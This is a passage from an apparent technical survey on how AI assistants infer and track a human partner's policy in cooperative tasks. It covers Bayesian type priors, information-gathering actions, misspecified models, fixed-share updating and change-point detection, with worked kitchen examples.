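HBA has to act while it is still learning. Different priors can lead to different opening moves, and the partner reacts to those moves. One of the generated types keeps to its part of a sequence until the other player departs from it, then plays defensively for the rest of the game. An assistant that opens with the wrong move against this type may identify it by the fifth round, but can't get it to return to the sequence.

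Planning further ahead can help if HBA plans far enough to steer the partner back towards a better outcome, but planning only a little further ahead sometimes made the prior matter more. If two types act alike for the next few rounds and differ later, an assistant that plans one round ahead chooses the same first action under either prior. One that plans five rounds ahead may reach the rounds where the types differ, so its first action can depend on which type the prior makes more likely.

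Albrecht and colleagues compared ten ways of computing the prior. One weighted each type in proportion to the tenth power of the payoff HBA could get against it in five rounds, so a type that allowed a 20% higher payoff got about six times the weight. This prior consistently raised HBA's payoffs compared with equal weights. A prior that favoured types that would get high payoffs themselves raised the partner's payoffs, the total and the fairness of the outcome. Putting almost all the weight on a random half of the types had no consistent effect, so the benefit didn't come just from concentrating the prior.

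These priors worked even though they were no more accurate than equal weights. They made HBA start by acting as if it could do well with its partner. When that was true, both players settled into a good pattern early; otherwise, HBA soon detected the mistake and adjusted. A designer might therefore want to choose a prior partly for the behaviour it produces, though an optimistic start could do more harm with a human partner than it did in these games.

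### Choosing actions that reveal more

So far, the assistant has waited for informative situations to come up. It could also create them, as when it left an onion on the counter to see whether the cook would pick it up. In the last row of the first table, the two cooks differ on only one trip in ten, so it takes about 55 trips to tell them apart. If the assistant could create an informative situation on every trip, it would need about six trips.

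To choose such actions, it needs a measure of how much an action is likely to teach it. The usual measure is the expected fall in entropy, where the entropy of a belief *b* is

$$H(b)=-\sum_{\pi}b(\pi)\ln b(\pi)$$

Entropy is zero when the assistant is certain and highest when all the candidates are equally likely. With two equally likely cooks, it is 0.69 nats. After one trip, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 and the entropy falls to 0.50 nats, an information gain of 0.19 nats.

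The expected gain equals the error of the first forecast in the earlier table, also 0.19 nats, because the expected gain is always the average KL divergence between each candidate's action probabilities and the combined forecast. The assistant learns most from an action when the candidates disagree about how the partner will respond. If every candidate predicts a random response, the assistant can be very unsure what the partner will do and still learn nothing from seeing it.

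HBA's exact calculation of the value of information is too slow for most tasks. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, use a simpler method for self-driving cars. The car earns an explicit reward for learning about another driver, added to its ordinary reward:

$$r=H(b_t)-H(b_{t+1})+\lambda\,r_{\text{goal}}$$

The researchers chose λ by experiment. The car considers sequences of its own actions and predicts how an attentive or a distracted driver would respond to each. It assumes that the driver knows its plan and responds to maximize the driver's own reward. It then carries out the best plan, observes the driver and plans again at the next time step.

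The researchers built the model of an attentive driver from recordings in a driving simulator, then reduced the weight given to avoiding collisions to model a distracted one. The car tested drivers in ways nobody had programmed. On a highway, it edged towards the other driver's lane or braked slightly in front of them, and at an intersection it inched forward. An attentive driver would respond to these moves, while a distracted one might not.

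Eight people aged 21 to 26 then drove in the simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. They paid attention to the road in some drives and played a phone game in others. Compared with a car that only watched, the car that tested them gave "attentive" a higher probability when they were attentive and a lower one when they were distracted. The passive car had sometimes picked the wrong type even in simulations where the drivers' behaviour matched the model exactly.

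The differences were highly significant, but the test statistics run into the thousands, which suggests that the analysis counted many moments from the same drive as separate data points. Because only eight people took part, the *p*-values probably overstate how well the result would hold for other drivers. Sadigh and colleagues measured only the accuracy of the car's belief, not whether the car drove better as a result.

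They also point out that they did not ask whether drivers minded being tested, and that a cautious driver might become aggressive when a car nudges into their lane. The test would then have changed the driving style it was meant to measure. The car limited some of the danger by moving back into its own lane or braking less sharply when a driver seemed distracted.

Other researchers have since built on the idea. In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), simulated cars tested a driver and used what they learned, which improved both the driver's experience and overall performance compared with passive learning. The method assumes that the way the driver responds doesn't change. *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (2025) extends the approach to groups of people.

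*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) uses the method of Sadigh and colleagues as a baseline, with a robot that plans four steps ahead. The paper argues that this robot may spend too long in situations it is unsure about, even when they are unlikely to reveal the person's goal. The paper's alternative gives each situation a fixed score for how informative it is. In principle, exact expected information gain is already low for a situation that reveals little, so the objection seems to apply more to approximations and wrong models of people than to the measure itself.

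In a shared kitchen, testing a partner also takes time that could go towards making soup. PACE, which earns extra reward for actions that help identify its partner, scored only about half as much as TALENTS in the previous section's comparison. Testing is most useful early in a long task, and when the candidates call for very different responses.

### Learning curves with real people

The calculations in this section give a rate for any pair of policies, but they don't show how quickly an assistant learns to predict a real person. A plot of prediction error against the number of actions the assistant has seen would show this most directly, but several recent studies with human players report averages instead.

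Average accuracy can hide whether an assistant is learning. Suppose one assistant correctly predicts half of its partner's first 20 trips and 80% of the next 80, while another predicts 74% correctly throughout. Both average 74% over 100 trips, but the first would do better than the second in a longer task and worse in a shorter one.

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* reports team scores and ratings for whole games between TALENTS and its human partners, which show that the assistant played well but not whether it settled on a suitable strategy after ten seconds or three minutes. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports average rewards for people playing Overcooked with an assistant that predicts its partner's behaviour. The full version of the assistant had the highest average on all five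 layouts, but these averages don't show when its predictions became good. Laidlaw and Dragan's main scores for the BPD, which adapts within a three-minute recording, are also averages over all time steps.

Sadigh and colleagues come closer to the missing curve by plotting the car's belief about real drivers over time. But that belief covers only two possibilities, and a car that correctly classifies a driver as distracted may still predict their steering badly.

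In *NestRL*, 25 people each played two rounds of five episodes with the NestRL agent and two with PACE. The NestRL agent delivered the dish in 79.6% of episodes, more often than PACE, and its delivery rate rose over the episodes within a round. The paper attributes the rise to the agent adapting to its partner, but the person was also getting used to the agent, and the delivery rate can't separate the two effects.

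Recording the assistant's prediction before each human action would help to separate them. TALENTS already predicts its partner's next action once for every cluster, so the researchers could plot its errors over time without a new experiment if they kept those predictions.

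## Partners who match none of the candidates

The previous section's guarantees assume that the partner's true policy is one of the candidates. When it isn't, the assistant's model is misspecified, and this is almost always the case with a real person. In studies from 2025 and 2026, both ROTE and the capability estimates of Tisnikar and colleagues were much less accurate with people than with simulated partners.

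### The least wrong candidate

Suppose a partner fetches onions on half of all trips and dishes on the rest. The assistant considers only two cooks, equally likely at first: one who fetches onions on 80% of trips and one who does so on 30%. Each onion trip multiplies the odds on the 30% cook by 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, and each dish trip multiplies them by 0.7/0.2, or 3.5. After 50 trips, 25 of each kind, the odds are about 900 to 1, so the assistant assigns 99.9% probability to a policy that its partner doesn't follow.

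The log odds between two wrong candidates depend on how far each one is from the partner's true policy π*:

$$\ln\frac{P(\pi_1\mid h_t)}{P(\pi_2\mid h_t)}\;\approx\;\ln\frac{P(\pi_1)}{P(\pi_2)}+t\,\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*\|\pi_2)-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*\|\pi_1)\big]$$

The KL divergence is 0.087 nats for the 30% cook and 0.223 for the 80% cook. The difference of 0.136 nats per trip adds up to 6.8 nats over 50 trips, which gives the 900 to 1. Berk (1966) proved more generally, in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, that under certain conditions the posterior concentrates on the candidate with the smallest divergence from the truth, or on several if they tie, however large that divergence is.

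In this example, learning makes the forecast worse. Before the first trip, the assistant averages the two cooks and gives an onion trip a probability of 0.55, close to the true 0.5. After 50 trips, its forecast is 0.30. A mix of 40% of the first cook and 60% of the second would give exactly 0.5, but the assistant applies Bayes' rule as if one candidate must be true, so it moves nearly all the weight onto the second cook.

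Part of the earlier guarantee still holds. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) point out in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* that the limit on total error doesn't require a true candidate if the error is measured relative to the best available candidate. Here the assistant's total error exceeds that of the 30% cook by at most 0.69 nats, but the 30% cook's total error grows by 0.087 nats on every trip.

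The figure of 900 to 1 is typical, but the odds vary from run to run. In about one run in six, the partner fetches at least 29 onions in 50 trips, and the odds then favour the 80% cook. Chance matters even more when two candidates are equally wrong. Grünwald and van Ommen use the example of candidates at 80% and 20% and a true share of 50%. After 100 trips, there is a 37% chance that the odds favour one of these cooks by at least a million to one. Later trips can reverse the odds, and Berk showed that in such cases the posterior need not settle.

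An assistant can also become more confident as its candidates fit worse. Suppose the candidates again fetch an onion on 80% and 20% of trips, but the partner fetches one every time. After 20 trips, the odds favor the 80% cook by about a trillion to one, even though such a cook would make 20 onion trips in a row only about 1% of the time. As *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) points out in a similar example, the learner also becomes more certain that future observations will follow the 80% pattern, even though past observations never have.

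The assistant's behaviour affects what the partner does, and therefore which candidate is closest. Suppose the partner fetches whatever the assistant fetched on its previous trip. The assistant considers only two candidates, an onion cook and a dish cook, and tries to fetch whatever its partner won't. If it thinks its partner is an onion cook, it fetches dishes. The partner then fetches dishes too, so the assistant decides that its partner is a dish cook and switches to onions, and the partner follows. The posterior swings back and forth, and the two collect the same thing on most trips. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) analyses learners of this kind. Their beliefs stay near the models that best fit the mix of actions taken so far, but that mix may keep changing.

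### When a wrong prediction matters

An assistant can be wrong about its partner and still finish the task. In an example from Albrecht and colleagues, the partner alternates between left and right, starting with left, and the task is complete once both players choose the same side. The assistant considers two candidates, one that always chooses right and one that repeats left, right, right. Each is wrong about half the time, but both correctly predict "right" on the second turn, so the assistant finishes then, whatever its posterior.

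Now suppose the assistant's only candidate alternates in the opposite order from its partner, starting with right. The assistant goes to the wrong side on every turn, expecting to meet its partner there. The first wrong prediction gives this candidate a likelihood of zero, which leaves the posterior undefined. Allowing for a small error rate, as ROTE does, keeps the posterior defined, but the assistant still goes to the wrong side because a sole candidate always has a posterior of 100%.

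Albrecht and colleagues call a list like this a critical type space. An assistant with such a list may enter a set of situations and never leave it, even though some action in each situation could still lead to finishing the task. It keeps choosing actions that it expects to work but that fail.

They also give a condition under which wrong candidates do no harm at all. It compares the real assistant with an ideal one that always knows its partner's type. The condition holds if someone can sort the possible situations into groups such that:

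- both assistants start in the same group;
- finished situations are never in a group with unfinished ones;
- from any two situations in the same group, the two assistants have the same probability of moving to each group next.

Computer scientists call such a matching a probabilistic bisimulation. If one exists, the real assistant has the same chance as the ideal one of finishing within any given number of steps. The two can take different actions, and the real assistant's predictions can be wrong. If a kitchen has two identical pots, an assistant may be wrong about which one its partner prefers without changing when the soup is ready.

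Existing programs can check the condition efficiently, but only for partners whose true behaviour the designer can write down. A designer could use this check to find out which kinds of partner a short list of candidates handles safely, but not to test the list against a partner whose behaviour is unknown. The condition also covers only whether the team finishes the task, not how many points it earns on the way.

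### Testing the leading candidate

The posterior can't show that all the candidates are bad, because it only compares them with each other. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, instead test whether a single candidate could plausibly have produced the partner's actions. After each action, their program:

1. uses the candidate to generate, say, 50 imaginary sequences of actions for the situations that really occurred;
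2. scores the real sequence and the imaginary ones, for example by how probable each action was compared with the candidate's most likely action;
3. fits a curve to the imaginary scores;
4. rejects the candidate if the real score is too unusual, with a *p*-value below 0.01.

The program can also test the assistant's overall forecast, averaged over all the candidates, as if it were one candidate.

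For the partner who fetches onions half the time, counting trips would be enough to detect the mismatch. A cook who fetches onions on 30% of trips would make 25 or more onion trips out of 50 only about 0.2% of the time. A test at the 1% level would therefore reject that candidate, even though it has 99.9% of the posterior probability.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy first tried the method on simulated players who chose actions with random probabilities and ignored each other. They ran 1,000 interactions of 10,000 steps, half with the correct candidate and half with a wrong one. With most combinations of scores, the program made the right decision at nearly 100% of steps, whether players had 2, 10 or 20 actions. A score based only on how often the player used each action did very badly with wrong candidates, because all these players used every action about equally often in the long run. Each check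 took less than 10 milliseconds.

They then used the evolved decision trees, neural networks and leader-follower players from their 78 games, all of which react to the other player. The program still usually accepted correct candidates but had mixed success rejecting wrong ones. A decision tree may have branches that the assistant's actions never trigger, and the test can't detect errors in those branches. Accuracy improved significantly when the assistant's side acted at random, especially for decision trees. It remained fairly low for neural networks, partly because some of them behaved almost identically.

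An average over 10,000 steps doesn't show how soon the program detects a wrong candidate, which matters because a partner may be there for only a few minutes. A human partner will also differ at least slightly from every candidate, so with enough data a good test will reject them all, including those whose errors do no harm. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest responding to a rejection by building new candidates or falling back on a cautious plan with the best guaranteed result.

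### Adding a candidate that learns

A simpler remedy is to add to each list a method that is sure to learn the partner's behaviour eventually. Albrecht and colleagues note that the lists then can't remain critical.

Suppose the assistant adds a third candidate to the 80% and 30% cooks, with all three equally likely at first. The new candidate is a cook whose share of onion trips is unknown. The assistant starts with a uniform prior over that share and updates it by counting trips. If onion and dish trips stay balanced, the new candidate becomes more probable than the 30% cook after about 14 trips. After 50, its posterior probability is 93%, and the assistant's forecast of an onion trip is 0.49, compared with 0.30 without the third candidate.

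If the partner is one of the two listed cooks, including the third candidate raises the limit on total prediction error by only 0.4 nats.

The learner can only predict behaviour it can represent. Albrecht and colleagues write that any standard method would learn to predict a partner who alternates between left and right, but a learner that only counts actions would settle on 50% for each side. To predict the alternation, it would also have to take the partner's previous move into account. In a real kitchen, a learner would help most with things the partner does often.

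### Broader priors and slower updates

A designer can also broaden the prior so that it leaves out fewer people. For example, a prior that allows every share of onion trips from 20% to 80% includes the partner at 50%. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extends Berk's result to models with infinitely many unknowns. If the prior meets certain conditions, the posterior still concentrates near the closest candidates, and a broader prior will often contain a closer one.

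Those conditions can fail in simple problems. Grünwald and van Ommen fitted curves to data in which half the points varied randomly around a straight line and half lay exactly on it. Their model assumed the same amount of random variation everywhere. The prior was broad and included the right line, but as the data grew, the posterior moved towards increasingly complicated curves. Over the first 100 points, its average squared error was about three times that of the best line. A prior over many policies could be similarly vulnerable if it is wrong about how randomly people act, though the experiment didn't model a partner.

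Their remedy is to weaken each update by raising the likelihood to a power η below 1, as Qu and colleagues did to describe how people learn about an opponent. With η = 0.1, the odds in favor of the 30% cook fall from 900:1 to 2:1, and the predicted probability of an onion trip is 0.47.

But a fixed η only delays the problem, since the odds reach 900 to 1 again after 500 trips. It also slows learning when the partner does match a candidate. Telling the original onion cook from the dish cook would take about 60 trips instead of six.

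Grünwald and van Ommen therefore choose η from the data with a method called SafeBayes. It picks the power under which a candidate drawn at random from the posterior would have best predicted each new observation. In their experiments, SafeBayes did much better than standard Bayes when the model was wrong and hardly worse when it was right, while learning η by Bayes' rule itself didn't work.

SafeBayes probably wouldn't help the assistant with the partner at 50%, because it favours a posterior concentrated on the best single candidate, which is still the 30% cook.

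A weaker update also has to give the right amount of uncertainty. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) explains that, when the model is misspecified, a 95% credible range can contain the best-fitting value far less than 95% of the time. An assistant that acts only when it is 95% sure could therefore act much too early.

### Lowering confidence in the model

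A robot that mainly needs to stay out of someone's way can respond to bad predictions by making vaguer ones. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to a small drone flying in a room where a person is walking. The drone's predictions come from a model in which the person heads for a known place by the most direct route, with Boltzmann errors. The method treats β as a measure of how well this model predicts the person, rather than how rational the person is.

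The drone keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates them by Bayes' rule after every movement. Suppose a person loses two points by walking away from the goal. They would do so 1.8% of the time if β = 2, and half the time if β = 0, which means they choose at random. One step away therefore multiplies the odds of β = 0 against β = 2 by 28. Between updates, the method moves the probabilities slightly towards one another, so older evidence counts for less and confidence can recover.

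In one example, the person steps around spilled coffee that is missing from the drone's model. A drone with fixed high confidence would keep predicting a straight path. With the updated β, the forecast spreads over more of the room, and the drone looks for a route with at most a 1% chance of collision. Fisac and colleagues report that using ten values of β significantly improved on using a single fixed value.

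The method assumes that the person doesn't react to the drone. More importantly for teamwork, the assistant can't infer what the person is doing from lower confidence. A drone can leave more space, but a cook choosing between fetching an onion and fetching a dish gains little from learning that its partner is unpredictable. Like Boltzmann rationality in general, the method also can't learn that someone steps around the same spot every day.

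### Which approaches are most exposed

All the approaches make some assumption about people, and they fail in different ways when it is wrong.

| Candidates | Partner who doesn't fit | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A short list of types | Anyone who isn't on the list | Confidence in the closest type |
| Goals and beliefs | Someone with an unlisted goal, or a habit that serves no goal | A sensible explanation that is wrong, which the assistant then applies to new situations |
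| Nested beliefs (I-POMDP) | The same people, and anyone who reasons more deeply than the model allows | Misreading of signals meant for the assistant |
| All policies, weighted by reward (BPD) | Someone whose habits earn little under the assumed reward | Slow learning, and poor forecasts in situations not yet seen |
| Strategies learned from data | Someone unlike the training partners | Forecasts that training did little to determine |

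The exact BPD is in one respect the least vulnerable to partners who match none of the candidates, because enough observations can reveal any habit, including a bad one. The neural network that approximates it doesn't have this guarantee.

When a person is far from optimal, it may take many observations before the forecast adapts to them. In the prior that Laidlaw and Dragan designed, β determines how much reward an error can lose before the prior nearly rules it out. With their commuter's rewards and α = 1, the forecast for route C, the worst one, is 61% after four trips by that route if β = 1, but only 12.5% if β = 10. With β = 10, the commuter has to take route C about 20 days in a row before the forecast reaches 50%.

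Assuming the wrong reward has the same effect. If the commuter takes route C for the view, the choice is good, but it looks like a serious mistake under the assumed reward, so the assistant learns to predict it just as slowly. What it learns also applies only to that trip, so it would still expect the commuter to take the fastest way to the shops. A model that included a liking for views could predict a scenic route there too.

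Identifying the closest type doesn't guarantee a good response to the individual. *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification* (Xing, Gu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a pet boarder with two ways of caring for cats. The first satisfied 600 of 1,000 owners and the second 500 of 1,000, so the first seems better for the type "cat". But the second was better for kittens and for adult cats when each group was counted separately. This can happen if the boarder mostly used the first way with whichever group was easier to please.

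An assistant that learns one response per type can make the same mistake if it practises each response with a different mix of partners. More data of the same kind won't correct this. Xing and colleagues instead reweight the practice games so that each response is paired with the same mix of individuals within a type.

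## Partners who change their behaviour

A partner can match one candidate policy closely for an hour and then stop matching it. For example, a cook who fetched onions all morning may switch to dishes after lunch.

A single policy can account for a partner's change in behaviour if the policy depends on the whole history, but many of the candidate policies in earlier sections depend only on the current situation or a few recent moves. To an assistant that uses these candidates, a partner who learns or gets tired appears to switch policies.

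### How consistent people are

In 1968, Walter Mischel raised the question of whether people behave consistently, and psychologists argued about it for more than a decade. *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency* (Diener and Larsen, 1984) studied 42 people on a total of 3,512 occasions. Single responses were rarely consistent from one occasion to another, but each person's averages were highly stable.

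A partly random policy, such as the onion cook's, would produce this pattern. But stable averages don't prove that the policy is fixed. A cook who fetches only onions on some days and only dishes on others also has a stable monthly average, and an assistant on a single shift needs to know which kind of day it is.

*The Person-Situation Debate*, part of a W. W. Norton personality textbook, cites Funder and Colvin's 1991 research on which kinds of behaviour are more consistent. How loudly someone talks tends to stay the same across situations, while goal-directed behaviour, such as trying to impress someone, depends more on the situation. Most of what a cook does is goal-directed. But a policy only requires people to have the same tendencies when the same situation recurs, and psychologists have found stable patterns of this kind.

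In *Situational similarity and personality predict behavioral consistency*, Sherman, Nave and Funder (2010) had 202 students describe a situation from the previous day, four times over four weeks. The students' consistency depended on their personality and on how similar their situations were. *People Are Inconsistent*, part of a textbook, cites this study among several that link consistency with maturity and self-control. An assistant may therefore need to learn how changeable its partner is, as well as what the partner is doing now.

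McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, trained a network to recognise chess players from their moves. Given 100 games by a player, it picked that player out of thousands of candidates with 98% accuracy. People evidently have habits that last from game to game, but a player can improve and still be recognisable.

### People who follow a robot's lead

Working with an assistant can change what people do. Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, studied people carrying a table through a door with a robot. The task goes better if the robot faces the door, because its sensor can then see the way out. The researchers made the opposite orientation look closer and kept only participants who chose it at first. Participants worked online, clicking to turn the table and watching the result on video.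 The table turned only if both partners chose the same direction.

In a study of 69 people who each turned a table with a robot, one robot estimated how willing each person was to follow it. It began by turning the table its own way and gave in if the person seemed unlikely to change. Of the people who worked with it, 57% ended up doing the task the robot's way, compared with 26% of those whose robot had learned their preference by swapping roles with them. This comparison included 46 of the participants. A third robot never gave in, so everyone had to follow it, and people trusted it less than the first.

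In a second experiment, 43 people did the task twice with the first robot, which started the second time with no memory of them. The share who followed it rose only from 47% to 53%, which could easily be due to chance. Everyone who had followed it the first time did so again, but only 13% of the others switched to following it. The others had come to trust the robot more, but had also become more confident in their own ability to do the task.

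In a third experiment, 58 people carried the table and then passed the robot in a hallway, where the person and the robot had to choose opposite sides. Of those who had insisted on their own way with the table, 79% insisted again in the hallway, while only half of those who had followed the robot followed it again. Willingness to adapt was therefore fairly stable when the task was the same, but it only weakly predicted behaviour in the next task.

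People also change their behaviour for reasons unrelated to the assistant. They get better at a task with practice, which may explain part of the rise in deliveries in the 2026 *NestRL* study. Newman, Paxton and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Linear Models for Fast Online Adaptation in Human-Agent Collaboration*, point out that people who repeat a task may also develop new preferences. Fatigue could change behaviour over a long shift, but experiments lasting a few minutes can't show this.

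### Why a fixed-policy posterior reacts slowly

Suppose a partner acts as the onion cook for 200 trips and then as the dish cook. Over the first 200 trips, onion trips typically outnumber dish trips by 120. Each extra onion trip multiplies the odds in favour of the onion cook by four, so by the switch they are about 10⁷² to 1.

After the change, the lead shrinks by an average of 0.6 per trip, the same rate at which it grew. The odds therefore take about 200 more trips to return to even. For almost all of that time, the assistant expects an onion on 80% of trips when the true figure is 20%.

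The delay in recognising a change is as long as the period of consistency before it. After a year of working with the onion cook, the assistant would need about another year to recognise the dish cook. Ordinary updating treats every observation as equally relevant, however old, which is correct only if the policy never changes.

### Fixed-share updating

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, dealt with the same problem in general form. They wanted to combine several sources of predictions when the best source may change over time. Here, the sources are the candidate policies. Their fixed-share method keeps a weight *w*ᵢ for each of *K* candidates and updates it in two steps after every action:

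$$\tilde w_i\;\propto\;w_i\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_i},\qquad\quad w_i^{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,\tilde w_i+\frac{\alpha}{K}$$

The loss ℓᵢ measures how badly candidate *i* predicted the action, η is a learning rate, and α is the share of total weight that the method spreads evenly over all candidates.

With log loss, ℓᵢ is −ln πᵢ(*a* | *s*), so when η is 1 the exponential equals πᵢ(*a* | *s*) and the left-hand formula is Bayes' rule. The right-hand formula is also Bayesian, and gives the correct belief about a partner who, before each new action, has a probability α of drawing a new policy at random from the list. This is a hidden Markov model, and *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) describes the standard way of updating beliefs in one, which alternates the same two steps. Setting α to zero gives ordinary Bayesian updating, and setting it to one makes the assistant forget everything after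 each action.

TALENTS uses this update with log loss to choose among its clusters. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* presents it as a way to limit regret, but with a learning rate of 1 the weights are exactly a Bayesian posterior for a partner who switches at random. A higher learning rate gives each observation more weight, and a lower one gives it less.

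Suppose the assistant uses a sharing rate of 1% with the two cooks. After every trip, each cook receives at least 0.5% of the weight. A long run of onion trips brings the odds on the onion cook to about 150 to 1, and they stay there. If the partner then becomes the dish cook, dish trips after the change only have to outnumber onion trips by four for the assistant to favour the dish cook. This takes about six or seven trips on average, compared with 200 for ordinary updating. This difference explains why TALENTS needed the sharing step to recover from a change of partner.

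A longer list of candidates slows the reaction, because each candidate gets a smaller part of the shared weight. With 1,000 candidates, each is guaranteed only 0.001%, and it would take about 14 trips to bring the dish cook's weight level with the onion cook's.

### The price of expecting a change

The sharing step also limits how confident the assistant can be about a partner who never changes. With two candidates and a 1% rate, its probability for the onion cook can't stay above 99.5%. This barely changes the forecast of the next trip, which drops from 80% to 79.6%. But an assistant that had to be 99.9% sure before taking a risky action would never take it.

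Random variation also has a larger effect. An onion cook will occasionally make four dish trips in a row by chance, and the assistant will then wrongly conclude that its partner has changed. With ordinary updating, four such trips after 200 earlier ones would barely change the assistant's estimate.

Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, give a limit on the total cost. They compare the method with a forecaster who knows in advance which candidate to use at every moment. If the partner goes through *m* periods, each with one policy, over *t* actions, the extra log loss is at most

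$$m\ln K\;+\;(m-1)\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}\;+\;(t-m)\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$$

The terms in the bound are the losses from finding the right candidate in each period, from the switches, and from the actions with no switch. The bound holds for any sequence of actions, so it doesn't require the partner to switch at random.

For the partner who is the onion cook for 200 trips and then the dish cook for another 200, sharing limits the loss to 10 nats, whereas ordinary updating would lose roughly 160. For a partner who remains the onion cook for 200 trips, the limit is 2.7 nats with sharing and 0.69 with ordinary updating. In this example, the increase of about 2 nats for a constant partner is small compared with the reduction of roughly 150 for one who switches roles.

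The rate still has to be reasonable. At 25%, the limit for the partner who switches once rises from 10 to 117 nats, because the method keeps discarding what it has learned. Koolen and de Rooij describe versions that learn the rate from the data or lower it over time. A falling rate suits someone who tries several approaches in a new kitchen and then settles on one, but it makes the assistant slower to notice a change months later. Another version makes switches between similar candidates more likely, which suits a cook whose share of onion trips drifts.

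### Adding probabilities instead of multiplying them

Albrecht and colleagues consider a partner who may change type at every step. In their example, one type always plays A, the other always plays B, and the partner's type is drawn at random at each step. Once the partner has played both actions, each type has assigned probability zero to one of them. The product posterior is then zero divided by zero, so the assistant has no forecast.

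They suggest adding up the probabilities of the partner's actions instead of multiplying them:

$$P(\theta\mid h_t)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\theta(a_k\mid h_k)$$

In the example, each type predicts about half the actions, so this "sum posterior" correctly gives each a probability near one half, the fraction of the time that type is in control.

The sum posterior can go wrong with a partner who never changes. Suppose the partner always plays A, and the candidates are a type that always plays A and a type that plays A or B with equal probability. Each action adds 1 to the correct type's total and 0.5 to the other's, so their probabilities stay at 2/3 and 1/3. Under the product posterior, the correct type's probability would approach 1. With the two cooks, the sum posterior for a steady onion cook settles at 68%, and the forecast of an onion trip at about 61%.

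Albrecht and colleagues prove that the sum posterior becomes correct if the average overlap and the average stochasticity both fall to zero over time. The average overlap is high when several types could have produced the same actions, and the average stochasticity is high when the types choose randomly. If both disappear, only one type could have produced each action, and the sum counts how often each type was in control.

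They argue that designers should avoid overlapping types anyway, because near-copies waste computation, and that a learning program usually acts less randomly as it gains experience. Both points are reasonable for artificial partners, but two people in the same kitchen will do many of the same things, so their types would overlap.

The sum posterior is also no faster to adapt to a lasting change. After 200 trips by the onion cook, it too needs about 200 by the dish cook to return to even odds, because it estimates how often each type has been in control over the whole history. Fixed-share updating instead estimates which type is in control now, the information an assistant usually needs to choose its next action.

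With several partners, the sum posterior can also fail to capture a pattern in how they divide the work. If two cooks keep swapping jobs so that exactly one fetches onions, the sum posterior assigns a 25% probability to each of the four combinations, including the two that never happen. Albrecht and colleagues correct this by multiplying the partners' probabilities within each step, then adding the products across steps.

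### Detecting the moment of change

An assistant can also keep using ordinary updating and watch for signs that its partner's behaviour has changed. A simple detector for the onion cook is a counter that goes up by one after each dish trip and down by one after each onion trip, but never below zero. When the counter reaches a set level, the assistant discards its old evidence and starts again. The level determines how long the assistant takes to notice a real change and how often it restarts by mistake.

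| Alarm level | Average trips to notice a change to the dish cook | Average trips between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 | 135 |
| 4 | 6.1 | 560 |
| 5 | 7.8 | 2,265 |
| 6 | 9.4 | 9,090 |

Raising the level by one adds less than two trips to the delay and cuts the rate of false alarms to about a quarter. The choice is harder when the candidates are more alike, because each trip then provides less evidence of a change.

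The counter works only because the assistant knows what the partner might change to. Suppose instead that the assistant starts by treating every possible share of onion trips as equally likely. The partner fetches onions on 160 of the first 200 trips, then on only 4 of the next 20. The assistant then predicts an onion on the next trip with probability 0.74 if it counts all 220 trips, or 0.23 if it counts only the last 20.

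Bayesian change-point detection handles changes in a partner's behaviour by treating the time of the last change as unknown. For each possible time, the assistant keeps a separate estimate based only on the actions since then. It weights these estimates by how well they have predicted the partner and averages their forecasts. The number of possible times grows with every action, so programs usually drop the least likely ones.

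A network can learn to handle such changes from examples. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* describes networks trained on sequences whose source changed at unknown moments. They came to predict much as if they were inferring when the changes happened. Laidlaw and Dragan trained their transformer for the BPD only on games in which the simulated cook kept one policy throughout, so it had no examples from which to learn to expect a switch.

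Newman and colleagues tested assistants that adapt without an explicit detector or posterior. A simulated person and an assistant put away 5, 10 or 25 objects, and the person corrected each mistake. The person's preferences changed without warning after the tenth of 20 rounds.

All the assistants became less accurate when the partner's preference suddenly switched to another random one. The assistant that lost the least accuracy used a large network to set up a small linear model, which it then adjusted after every correction. In the task with 25 objects, a transformer that retrained between rounds recovered faster, but each update took about 400 million operations, compared with 1,250 for the small model. No real people took part, and a sudden random switch may be harsher than most changes of preference in a kitchen.

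### When the assistant causes the change

Fixed-share updating and change-point detection treat a partner's change of policy as independent of the assistant's actions. They can't predict that a person will start turning the table the other way because the robot assistant did. To predict this, the assistant needs a model of how its partner responds to it.

In Nikolaidis and colleagues' model, a person follows one "mode", or way of doing the task, and remembers the last three steps. If the robot has been following another mode, the person switches to it with probability α, the person's adaptability. (This α is unrelated to the sharing rate.) The robot considers five values of α, from 0 to 1, and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule.

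If all five values are equally likely at first, the robot expects the person to switch with probability 0.5. This falls to 0.25 after the person has insisted once, and to 0.17 after they have insisted twice. The robot weighs this probability against how much better its own way is, and gives in when pushing further is no longer worthwhile. The model is far simpler than an I-POMDP because it has only one unknown number and doesn't represent what the person believes about the robot.

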